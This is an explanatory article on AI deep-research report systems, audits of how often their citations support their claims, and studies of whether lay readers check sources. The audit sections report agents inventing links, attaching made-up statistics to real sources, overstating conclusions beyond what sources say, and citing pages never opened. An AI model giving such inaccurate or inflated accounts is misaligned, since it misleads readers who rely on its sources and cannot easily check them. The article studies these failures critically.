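# Can lay users trust AI-generated research reports? What visible sources and probabilities do to accuracy and to belief

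## What is an AI research report, and what would it mean to trust one?

An AI research report is a long, sourced answer written by software that plans its own searches and reads web pages with little human help. Companies usually sell this as "deep research". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its version in February 2025, promising reports "at the level of a research analyst" within 5 to 30 minutes (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Google says its system usually takes 5 to 10 minutes (*Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*).

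Many readers of these reports are lay users, meaning they don't know enough about the subject to judge the claims themselves. A cardiologist reading about statins can spot a wrong dose, but a patient has to rely on the links, the explanation and perhaps a stated probability. The open question is whether those features help the patient tell right claims from wrong ones or only make all the claims easier to believe.

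### How a system makes a report

The systems differ in detail, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for research, describes them as converging on one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. The work is done by agents, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that run in a loop and can call tools such as a search engine. Two detailed public accounts of the research loop are *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), in which Hirsch, Wan and colleagues took apart three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

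To plan the report, a lead agent splits the question into smaller ones. In AI-Q, a separate planning agent drafts the outline. In MS-Agent, the lead agent plans the report's structure before any agent has searched the web.

**Searching.** The lead agent hands the smaller questions to other agents. Anthropic's system typically starts three to five of them at once, and its instructions suggest 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten agents for a complex question. The search tool returns only a title, an address and a snippet for each result, and the agent must fetch a page to read its text (*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, 2026). The agent therefore decides which pages to read based on a few lines from each, and it can choose badly. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions chose content farms tuned for search engines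 over academic PDFs, so the company added guidance on source quality to its prompts.

**Reading and note-taking.** A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the systems compress what they fetch. In MS-Agent, a small model summarizes each page, up to a limit of 50,000 characters, and another agent turns the summaries into notes. *DAGent* (2026), another research system, prompts its agent to keep a running "Fact Sheet" of key facts, figures and dates with their sources.

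Hirsch and colleagues compare this stage to a game of telephone. They sampled up to about 200 outputs from each type of agent and had a language model judge whether each output followed from the agent's inputs and kept the right citations. In AI-Q, excerpts from a single page failed 3.8% of the time, while notes that merged several pages failed 70.8% of the time. AI-Q uses a small model to take notes, which may explain much of the higher rate, and the judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of the 50 sentences checked. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

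The lead agent eventually stops the search, and the system writes the report. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which this happens when the lead agent rates the material as sufficient or when the system reaches a preset computing limit, so the system may write a report before the lead agent considers the material sufficient.

**Attaching links.** Some systems keep source addresses with their notes. Anthropic's system adds citations after the report is written, using a separate agent that goes through the report and the collected documents to find places for them. Such a link means that the agent matched a sentence to a page, but the sentence may have come from somewhere else.

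One of the error chains that Hirsch and colleagues traced in AI-Q runs through most of these steps. The claim was about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. The search tool's summary of the results included a commitment to feed tracking data into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages contained that commitment. The note-taking agent copied it along with the web addresses that came with it. The lead agent then put a softer version into the report, with three links. All three lead to real articles, and a reader who glanced at them would find the right topic and the right office.

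### What the reader sees, and what stays hidden

ChatGPT and Gemini let users see some of how a research report is made. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the research plan before the search begins and follow the progress. The finished report includes a table of contents, citations or source links, a list of sources and an activity history. Gemini also offers an editable plan.

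Some systems attach confidence scores to their claims. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built an agent that scores individual claims and revises its score at each step of thinking, searching and reading. The score can rise when new pages agree with the emerging conclusion and fall when they conflict with it. The researchers say the score reflects how well the evidence gathered so far supports the conclusion, and does not directly estimate the probability that the answer is correct. A lay user who sees a percentage next to a claim will probably read it as the probability that the claim is correct.

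The pages a system reads but doesn't cite are harder to see. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search chatbots in March and April 2025. These were simpler systems than report-writing agents, but the agents may behave similarly. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. For OpenAI's models the two numbers nearly matched, which the researchers attributed to trimmed logs. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, found that reports also routinely contain claims that don't originate in the documented search. It leaves open whether these claims come from unlogged reasoning or are invented.

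An activity history can't show the searches that the system never ran. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent that happens to open a supportive document first may phrase its next query in similar terms, open more supportive documents and stop before it finds any counterevidence. To measure the effect, they took 200 questions from systematic reviews, fixed the pool of studies for each, and changed only the order in which the search tool listed them. They scored every study from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). When supporting studies came first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies the agents read shifted by about 0.24. The size of the shift may not carry over to commercial products, because the two models were small and had only four rounds of search, and real search engines don't sort results by verdict. But readers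 of commercial reports still face the same problem, because every citation can be accurate while nothing on the page shows that the selection was lopsided.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is an attitude, a reader's confidence that a report is right. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a claim from the report or acting on it. One often occurs without the other. Someone in a hurry may act on a report they don't much trust, and someone who trusts a system may still look up the most important figure for themselves.

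Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, so a reader who rejects everything isn't relying on the system appropriately either.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the aid misses and to act on its wrong advice. For example, a patient who asks for a report on a new medicine might never look for a dangerous interaction that the report leaves out, or might take a wrong dose that the report gives.

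A related error is the illusion of verification, which is a reader's belief that a claim has been checked because signs of checking, such as links, are visible. A sentence has citation support if the cited page backs it, and a claim is an unsupported statement if none of the report's sources backs it. The links on both can look the same.

The standard for stated probabilities is calibration, which means that they match how often the claims turn out to be true. Of the claims marked 80%, for example, about 80% should be true. OpenAI conceded at launch that its system was weak at calibration. Even good calibration may not help a reader much. If a report makes 40 claims, 32 of them true, and marks every one 80%, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the reader can't tell from them which eight claims are false.

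Some systems also revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, moving from a prior (the probability before the evidence) to a posterior (the probability after it). How far the probability should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. For example, a prior of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 12 to 7, which is a posterior of about 63%.

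### A test for any feature

Let $a_T$ be the share of a report's true claims that a reader accepts, and $a_F$ the share of its false claims that the reader accepts. A feature such as links or a confidence score informs the reader if it widens the gap $a_T - a_F$. If it raises both shares alike, it merely persuades. (In medical testing the same difference goes by the name of Youden's index.)

In this invented example, a report contains 32 true claims and 8 false ones. The table shows averages over many readers, which is why some numbers are fractions.

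| Reader accepts | True beliefs | False beliefs | False share of accepted claims | $a_T - a_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of true, 60% of false | 19.2 | 4.8 | 20% | 0 |
| 80% of true, 80% of false | 25.6 | 6.4 | 20% | 0 |
| 80% of true, 40% of false | 25.6 | 3.2 | 11% | 40 points |

Suppose the first row describes readers of a plain report, and the second describes readers of the same report with links added. The links have made readers more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A fifth of what they believe from the report is still false, but because they believe more of it, they now hold 6.4 false beliefs instead of 4.8. The third row shows the links working as intended.

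Whether pure persuasion is bad for the reader depends on the topic. Moving from the first row to the second adds 6.4 true beliefs and 1.6 false ones, which is fine if the topic is hotels but possibly terrible if it is drug doses. Studies also need to report the shares of true and false claims that readers accept, because the gap between them doesn't show how many true claims readers reject. Readers who accept half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones also score 40 points, but they reject 16 true claims.

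The test is hard to run because researchers have to show people both true and false claims and know which are which. A survey that finds higher trust does not measure either share. For instance, Yuan and colleagues state that their confidence scores significantly increase user trust, which could describe either the second or the third row of the table.

### Two hopes for visible sources

The first hope is that sources let anyone check a report. Google promotes its product by inviting users to click through the citations and verify the source, and OpenAI also says its links are there for checking. The argument has some merit, because a reader without the training to judge a claim about kidney function often needs only patience to see whether it matches a paragraph on a linked page. Not every reader has to check, since one who finds a bad citation can warn the rest.

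The weak point of verification is the effort it takes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this effort goes into tracing, which means working out which passage supports which sentence, what the system ignored and where the evidence conflicts. Few readers open the links, and those who do may find that the page doesn't support the claim.

The second hope is that requiring citations makes the system more reliable, whether or not any reader clicks on them. Developers can automatically compare each sentence with its cited page, count the failures and try to fix the causes. Hirsch and colleagues tried a very simple version of this. They added one instruction telling AI-Q's lead agent not to use information without citations, and ran it on 50 questions. The share of claims with adequate citation support rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and report quality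 held steady. The standard errors on those shares are 3.9 and 3.2 points, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

This kind of discipline would help by cutting the number of false claims in the report. It would leave the reader's judgment, which the test measures, unchanged. If the invented report above had 4 false claims instead of 8, a reader who accepted 80% of true and false claims alike would end up with 3.2 false beliefs, the same number as the discerning reader in the third row. But a sentence supported by its citation isn't necessarily true. The source may be wrong, or the search may have missed studies that contradict it.

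## Do the cited sources support what the reports say?

The cited sources often don't support what the reports say. In audits from 2025 and 2026, the share of links that led to a page backing the attached sentence ranged from 17% to 94%, depending on the system, how much it searched and how the auditors counted. Generative search engines, which answer a question with a short text and links, had the same problem before research reports did. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang for the finding that these engines often cite inaccurately and sometimes attribute claims to irrelevant or non-existent sources.

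### How a citation can fail

The crudest failure is a link to a page that never existed, like the invented cases in some court filings. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems of the 2025 generation. They classed a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 13.3% of the links from Google's Gemini research agent were invented, and another 5.2% led to real pages that had gone offline. For OpenAI's agent, 3.5% were invented and 6.6% led to pages that had gone offline. The archive doesn't save every page, so some of the "invented" links may once have worked.

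The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links combined, against 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Gemini's agent accounts for that gap, since OpenAI's invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight models did. Subject also made a difference in a separate test on experts' questions, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to open in healthcare and medicine, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

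Readers can discover a dead link with one click, but it takes them much longer to discover that a real page on the right topic doesn't contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models as research agents and checked the links they cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links opened and at least 80% were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the facts in the sentence. A quick look at the page will therefore reassure most readers even when the fact isn't there. Hirsch and colleagues found a blatant form of this error in TrajectoryKit, whose lead agent repeatedly attached a made-up, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

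In milder cases, the cited page supports a weaker claim than the one in the report. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, a report described a method for training a model across several institutions without pooling their data. It claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the cited sources, the method reduces that problem and the privacy risk without fully solving either.

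A source can also be real and accurately described but still be a poor choice. A report on blood pressure might cite a ten-year-old guideline that a newer one has replaced. The guideline would support the report's claim, but the advice would be out of date. Other sources are unrelated to the subject. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a research system for business questions, audits several rivals. One of them, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references across twenty outputs, but about 40% of its valid references came from unrelated fields.

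Some reports list sources at the end that they never cite in the text. In the DeepTRACE audit, You.com's research agent listed 57 sources per report and never cited two thirds of them, which makes a report look better researched than it is. AI tools also use sources without citing them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14% to 53% of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite.

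**Links added after writing.** Anthropic's system, as described earlier, adds citations once the report is finished. This isn't wrong in itself, but an agent searching for a page to match a finished sentence has no reason to look for pages that contradict it. Saxena and colleagues (2025), whose comparison Onweller and colleagues cite, found a trade-off between coverage and correctness in choosing whether to add citations during or after writing.

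Agents also cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues examined 65 reports from each of two 2026 models with web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Luna had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). About two thirds of each model's reports cited no page that the model had opened. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which rarely include caveats from further down the page.

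Finally, every link can be sound while the selection is one-sided, as in the experiment on search order described earlier.

### The DeepTRACE audit

DeepTRACE measures several of these failures at once. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine public search and research products 303 questions and collected the answers as of August 27, 2025. Of the questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies, and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

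A language model split each answer into statements and marked those that helped to answer the question as relevant. The researchers then made two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the support grid, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the model judged that source $j$ backs statement $i$. Two of the audit's measures follow directly:

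$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}S_{ij}}{\sum S_{ij}}$$

In the researchers' illustration, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations are correct, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid has ten places where a source backs a statement, and the answer correctly cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. One of the six relevant statements has no support from any listed source, so the unsupported share is 1/6.

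The results for the five research agents were:

| Research agent | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | Listed sources never cited | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 0% | 54.7% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% | 32.6% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% | 14.5% | 80.1% |

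The researchers summarize citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The lower end is Gemini's figure, which is 40.3% in their text but 50.3% in their table.

Perplexity's 97.5% figure needs some caution. Its answers averaged about 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant, and about six citations. If 58% of those citations were correct, each answer had three or four correct ones on average. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, almost none of the correct citations belonged to a relevant statement. That is possible but odd. The model used as a judge may have misclassified which statements were relevant.

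The judging had other flaws. On 100 support decisions, the model's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.62, which the researchers call moderate agreement. About 15% of the source pages didn't open for the auditors, often because of a paywall, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. These problems could shift every number in the table, but they can hardly explain the gap between GPT-5 and the others.

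Debate questions such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" were slanted. An answer counted as one-sided if it contained no statement for one of the two sides. A single opposing sentence was enough to pass, yet more than half of every agent's answers failed. A list of reasons is a fair reply to someone who asks why something can't work. But GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers in both directions when the researchers framed the same debate each way. A lay user who asks a slanted question may therefore get a well-sourced report that leans the same way, without knowing that the opposite question would have produced an equally well-sourced reply.

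### Where in the system the errors arise

Developers can't tell from an audit of finished reports which part of the system to repair. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors backwards through their three open-source systems on 20 questions. For each sentence in the final report that needed a citation but lacked adequate support, they checked whether it was correctly cited and followed from the material the lead agent had received. If so, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the material, and continued back until they found a mistake or reached an original web page.

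In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors started with the lead agent, which writes the report. The note-taking agent accounted for 14.8%, the search agent for 0.4% and the planner for none. In MS-Agent, the lead agent and the agent that writes the chapters each caused about half. In TrajectoryKit, the lead agent caused all of them.

This looks strange for AI-Q, because its note-taking agent makes mistakes far more often than its lead agent (70.8% of sampled sentences against 30.9%). It is partly explained by the many bad notes that never reach the report, and partly by the method, which traces errors backward from the end and stops at the first mistake. If the note-taking agent invents a claim and the lead agent then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error only to the lead agent. The 84.7% may therefore overstate how much developers could gain by fixing the lead agent alone.

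For a reader, the type of error matters more than its origin. AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit gave adequate citations for 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of their claims respectively, but they made different kinds of errors. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were inventions, meaning statements that didn't follow from the agent's material. The rest were citation faults, such as a missing link, a link that covered only part of the sentence, or reliance on a note that had no source. Inventions made up only about 11% of MS-Agent's errors, so its low score mostly reflects faulty citations. Some of its reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were inventions.

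### Why the figures differ so much

Perplexity's research agent scored 58.0% for citation accuracy in the DeepTRACE audit and 90.2% in another audit from the same year. The higher figure comes from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 research tasks written by experienced specialists, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model extracted each statement that had a link, merged duplicates and judged whether the linked page supported the statement. The four research agents scored from 78.0% (OpenAI) to 90.2% (Perplexity). Two Claude models with ordinary web search scored about 94%, and one of Perplexity's search models scored 39%.

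Much of the disagreement between audits comes from what they count. Imagine a report with 100 factual sentences. Sixty have a link, and 48 of those links lead to a page that backs the sentence. Of the other 52 sentences, 20 happen to have support from some other page in the source list. Three reasonable measures then give three different pictures of this report:

| Measure | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
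| Linked sentences that their own link backs | Du and colleagues | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| All sentences that their own link backs | Hirsch and colleagues | 48 of 100, or 48% |
| All sentences that no listed source backs | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 32 of 100, or 32% |

A system can do well on the first measure by adding links only where it is sure of them, but it loses points on the second for every missing link. *DREAM* (2026), another benchmark, gave two open-source agents scores close to zero for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely tied their claims to specific sources.

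Results also depend heavily on whether partial support counts. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back up clinical answers with word-for-word quotes. Only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims had quotes that fully established them. Counting partly supported claims whose missing evidence was somewhere in the text the model had read raised the figure to 85.1%. The higher figure is a better guide to whether the model made things up, but the lower one matters more to a patient who has only the quotes to go on.

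Onweller and colleagues used strict rules, which helps to explain their low figures. They applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own, and they failed any fact for which the evidence was absent or uncertain. They also found that links backed their facts less often when the models could search more, which is a concern for products that advertise how many pages they read. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of links that backed their facts fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed on topic throughout. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

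*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark by Perplexity, which sells one of the tested systems. Its prominent "citation quality" score measures whether a report cites the primary documents on an expert-written list, such as the original company filing instead of a news story about it. Perplexity's own agent came first with 64.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search (56.2%), Gemini (51.5%) and OpenAI's o3 agent (45.8%). These scores don't measure how many of a report's sentences are supported by its sources. Perplexity's first place is also somewhat suspect because the tasks came from its own users, although the company sent back for revision any task on which its agent scored above 90%.

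Most of these audits use a language model to decide what counts as support, and the choice of model also affects the scores. DRACO used three models to grade the same reports. Perplexity's best agent got an overall score of 70.5% from one, 50.4% from another and 75.5% from the third. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, so such scores are more useful for comparing products than for judging how far to rely on one. Human judges wouldn't fully solve this problem. When two people rated the same 73 claims on a five-point scale for Singha Roy and colleagues, they gave the same score only 58% of the time, though they were almost always within one point.

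Audits also differ in their questions and dates. A slanted debate question calls for a different answer from a specialist's research task, and companies update their products without announcing every change. The length of the output also varied widely. Du and colleagues counted an average of 111 supported citations in each Gemini report, while the DeepTRACE averages imply about five citations per Gemini answer, so the two teams evidently evaluated very different texts under the same product name. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons across benchmarks have to account for such differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

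### Systems from the second half of 2026

Newer models still have this problem. In an October 2026 audit, Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol) and Gemini Deep Research. They checked only each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then compared the conclusion with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers count a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

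Across four sets of questions, the judge gave a score of 3 or more to 23% to 32% of the conclusions from Luna and Sol, 45% to 54% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% from Claude Sonnet 5, and 85% to 93% from Gemini. Scores of 5 were rare, so most of these conclusions had some basis in the sources but went too far. The true rates are probably lower, because one of the human raters agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of 3 or more. Even so, a sentence that misleads by overstating its sources can pass an ordinary citation check, which only tests whether some page supports it.

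The researchers also tested whether the models overstated their conclusions because they hadn't read the documents. They gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of every document the original reports cited, and instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents alone helped only a little, as did the instructions alone for Luna. Models seem to need both the caveats in the documents and instructions to reflect them.

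*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined how six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describe earlier work on a research question. In one test the researchers supplied the papers, so that a bad search couldn't cause errors. Independent checks still rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match for the question. With so few claims, the uncertainty interval is wide (38% to 100%). The papers were real and on a related subject, which makes this kind of error hard for a lay user to notice.

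We can't tell from these audits whether citation support is improving, because they used different methods from the 2025 ones. Within a single audit, newer models don't always do better. Onweller and colleagues found that 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's links supported the facts they were cited for, compared with 54% for its successor, Opus 4.6.

### What a rate means for a whole report

Even a high rate of support leaves some unsupported claims in a long report. If 95% of claims have support, which is better than any of the research agents above achieved, a report with 60 claims contains three unsupported ones on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that such a report contains none is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. At 80% support, the average rises to twelve.

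GPT-5's agent had the lowest share of unsupported statements in the DeepTRACE audit, 12.5%, but it also wrote the longest reports. Its reports had about 124 relevant statements each, so about 15 statements per report were unsupported.

Spot checks can easily miss unsupported claims. If 3 of a report's 60 claims lack support and a reader checks five at random, there is a 77% chance that all five will be supported. Errors may also cluster, for example when several sentences depend on one misread page. In that case, more reports would be free of errors, and the rest would have more errors than the average suggests.

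### Supported claims can be false

If a health website misprints a dose and a report copies it, the claim is false, but any audit that compares the report's sentences with the cited pages will count the citation as correct. Zhu and colleagues (2026), cited by Singha Roy and colleagues, showed that a single misleading document can lead an agent to false conclusions in its final report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

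Unsupported claims can also be true. Smolagents, one of the two agents that scored near zero for citation integrity in *DREAM*, had the highest factual accuracy of the three agents tested. However, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found no source for at least 15% to 20% of the claims in either the cited pages or the other search results, and these claims scored lower for factual accuracy than the rest. ChatGPT's claims from uncited search results were almost as accurate as its properly cited ones. A missing or mismatched link is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

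## Do readers check the sources, and if not, why not?

Most readers open few of the links in an AI answer, and many open none. The studies below cover chatbots, search summaries and a writing tool, but none logged clicks in a long research report. Checking all 60 links in a report takes far more clicking than checking ten in a chatbot answer, so readers of long reports probably open an even smaller share.

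### What readers do with the links

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates question nine AI systems, including the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but received no instructions about the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT's links got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The pattern held even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated the least accurate of the nine.

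We can't estimate how often the general public checks sources from a study of twelve students. The students had nothing at stake in their answers, and a cursor log doesn't record when someone reads a link's address without hovering over it. But they were asked to judge accuracy, which should have made them check more than they would in ordinary reading.

Everyday browsing records also suggest that readers rarely check sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 900 US adults through March 2025. About 12,600 of their Google searches produced an AI summary above the usual results. Users clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with a summary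 (26%) than after seeing one without (16%).

The 1% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Many searches don't need checking, the typical summary was only 67 words long, and Pew recorded only the first three links in each summary. The drop from 15% to 8% doesn't prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows them more often for questions and long searches, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. But even if the true click rate were several times higher, very few users would be checking the sources.

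People whose work depends on accuracy check sources only slightly more than other readers. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 creative professionals, including journalists and documentary makers, an AI assistant for developing climate stories. Its answers contained quotes with numbered badges that opened the source when clicked. During 20 minutes of script editing, only 11 participants opened any source. The average time spent with a source open was 105 seconds.

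Click logs don't show what readers were thinking. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues had 20 people at a London university think aloud while using Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. In most cases, seeing that an answer had citations was enough to convince them, especially if the answer sounded plausible. One participant said that opening the website would be an extra step when the answer already had the needed information.

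Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and approved of one link because addresses ending in .org or .org.uk are "usually more legitimate". The participant opened it and found a page about Sage & Thyme, a training course that teaches people to talk to someone in distress. The participant then had some doubts but still judged the claim about bleeding and bruising correct because it sounded logical. So readers may keep believing a claim even after they open its source and find it useless.

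Seymour and colleagues suggest that their participants trusted citations because citations in academic work are usually accurate. Other readers may be warier. The study can explain why people skip checks, but 20 interviews are too few to measure how common each reason is.

### What readers say they do

The Copilot users commonly said they would check anything with real consequences before acting on it. Many would have used a search engine, which is also where Copilot gets its material. A second search can catch an invented fact, but it may also bring up the same misleading page that the AI used.

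Academics have more practice at checking, and what they do is closer to what they say they do. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 doctoral students and postdocs use AI tools for half an hour on tasks from their own research. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about verification. Many participants followed links, looked up authors and searched for references elsewhere. Nine said they didn't trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful.

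Six of the 16 participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. That saves effort if they discard most of what they find. But the researchers point out that readers may never do the later check, and the claim will already have shaped what they think. Six participants noticed errors and moved on. One saw that the tool had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4V", and decided it made no difference.

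The academics often checked when something in the answer clashed with what they already knew, such as a claim credited to the wrong author. More worrying for lay users, people new to a topic had no prior knowledge to compare the answer with and often accepted it. One participant warned about taking information at face value on unfamiliar subjects, yet during the task came across a method they had never heard of and concluded that it was, "I guess, useful".

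Readers can also stop checking after one check succeeds. One postdoc who had received inaccurate quotes from ChatGPT checked a new one against the paper, found its two halves in neighbouring sentences, and then didn't check the next two quotes. One correct quote is weak evidence that the others are correct.

Questionnaires don't capture these checking habits well. Xu and colleagues gave the creative professionals a version of the assistant with extra visual cues. The professionals then hovered over citations about six times as often but rated checking as no easier than before, so a survey about checking might have missed the change.

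### What checking costs

If a report has 60 cited claims and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes three hours. A reader who could have researched the question by hand in three hours would save no time by checking the report instead.

A check can take three minutes because the reader has to open the page, find the right passage and compare it with the claim. Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw participants try to save time by searching the page for the AI's wording, which failed when the AI had rephrased the source. One participant searched for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and had to search again without "theory". Checking a scientific paper can take much longer, and a paywall can prevent it entirely.

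Skipping most checks can therefore be rational. A check is worthwhile if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the claim is wrong, $d$ is the probability that the check would reveal it, $L$ is the loss from believing the wrong claim, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Say that 5% of claims are wrong and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. A three-minute check then pays off only if the error would cost the reader more than 75 minutes, or the equivalent in money or worry. A museum's opening hours fall below that line, since the worst outcome is a wasted trip across town. The dose of a medicine is far above it.

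By this reasoning, a sensible reader would spend 15 minutes checking the five or so claims that the decision depends on. Some of the academics did something similar. The participant who accepted "GPT-4" without checking it still wanted to know where the paper's data came from, because the point of the task was to understand the dataset.

This calculation's weakness is that readers have to guess $p$. A reader who thinks 0.5% of claims are wrong, when 5% are, will check a claim only if an error would waste more than 12.5 hours, ten times the correct threshold. Readers who never check also rarely discover the errors that would correct their guess. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, says in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that people who never learn the truth have no reason to question the tool.

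The calculation also goes wrong when someone else bears the loss. A consultant can save three minutes by skipping a check, but a resulting mistake harms the client. A lay user also may not know which five claims matter most. In a report on a new medicine, the decisive claim could be a passing remark about kidney function.

Deadlines make checking even harder. Four of the creative professionals said the time limit had kept them from checking more, and some would otherwise have read the sources or searched Google. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because people also fail to check when it takes only a glance.

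### Automation bias in the cockpit

Psychologists have studied this in flight simulators. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the aid.

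Students with the aid missed problems it failed to announce (omission errors) and followed its wrong recommendations even though the instruments contradicted them (commission errors). They could see the correct reading without opening a page or searching for a passage.

*Automation*, a NASA report from the same line of research, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. It concluded that the omission errors, at least, came from having the aid and not from a general tendency to complacency, which suggests that the students weren't simply careless. It also found that people with the aid did modestly better on the events where it didn't fail. Whether an aid helps overall, including an AI research report, therefore depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are.

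Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained them in terms of attention. When people have several tasks at once, the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who is steering and talking on the radio looks less often at a gauge that the computer already watches. Similarly, someone who reads a report while trying to write an essay or prepare for a doctor's appointment could be less likely to check its links.

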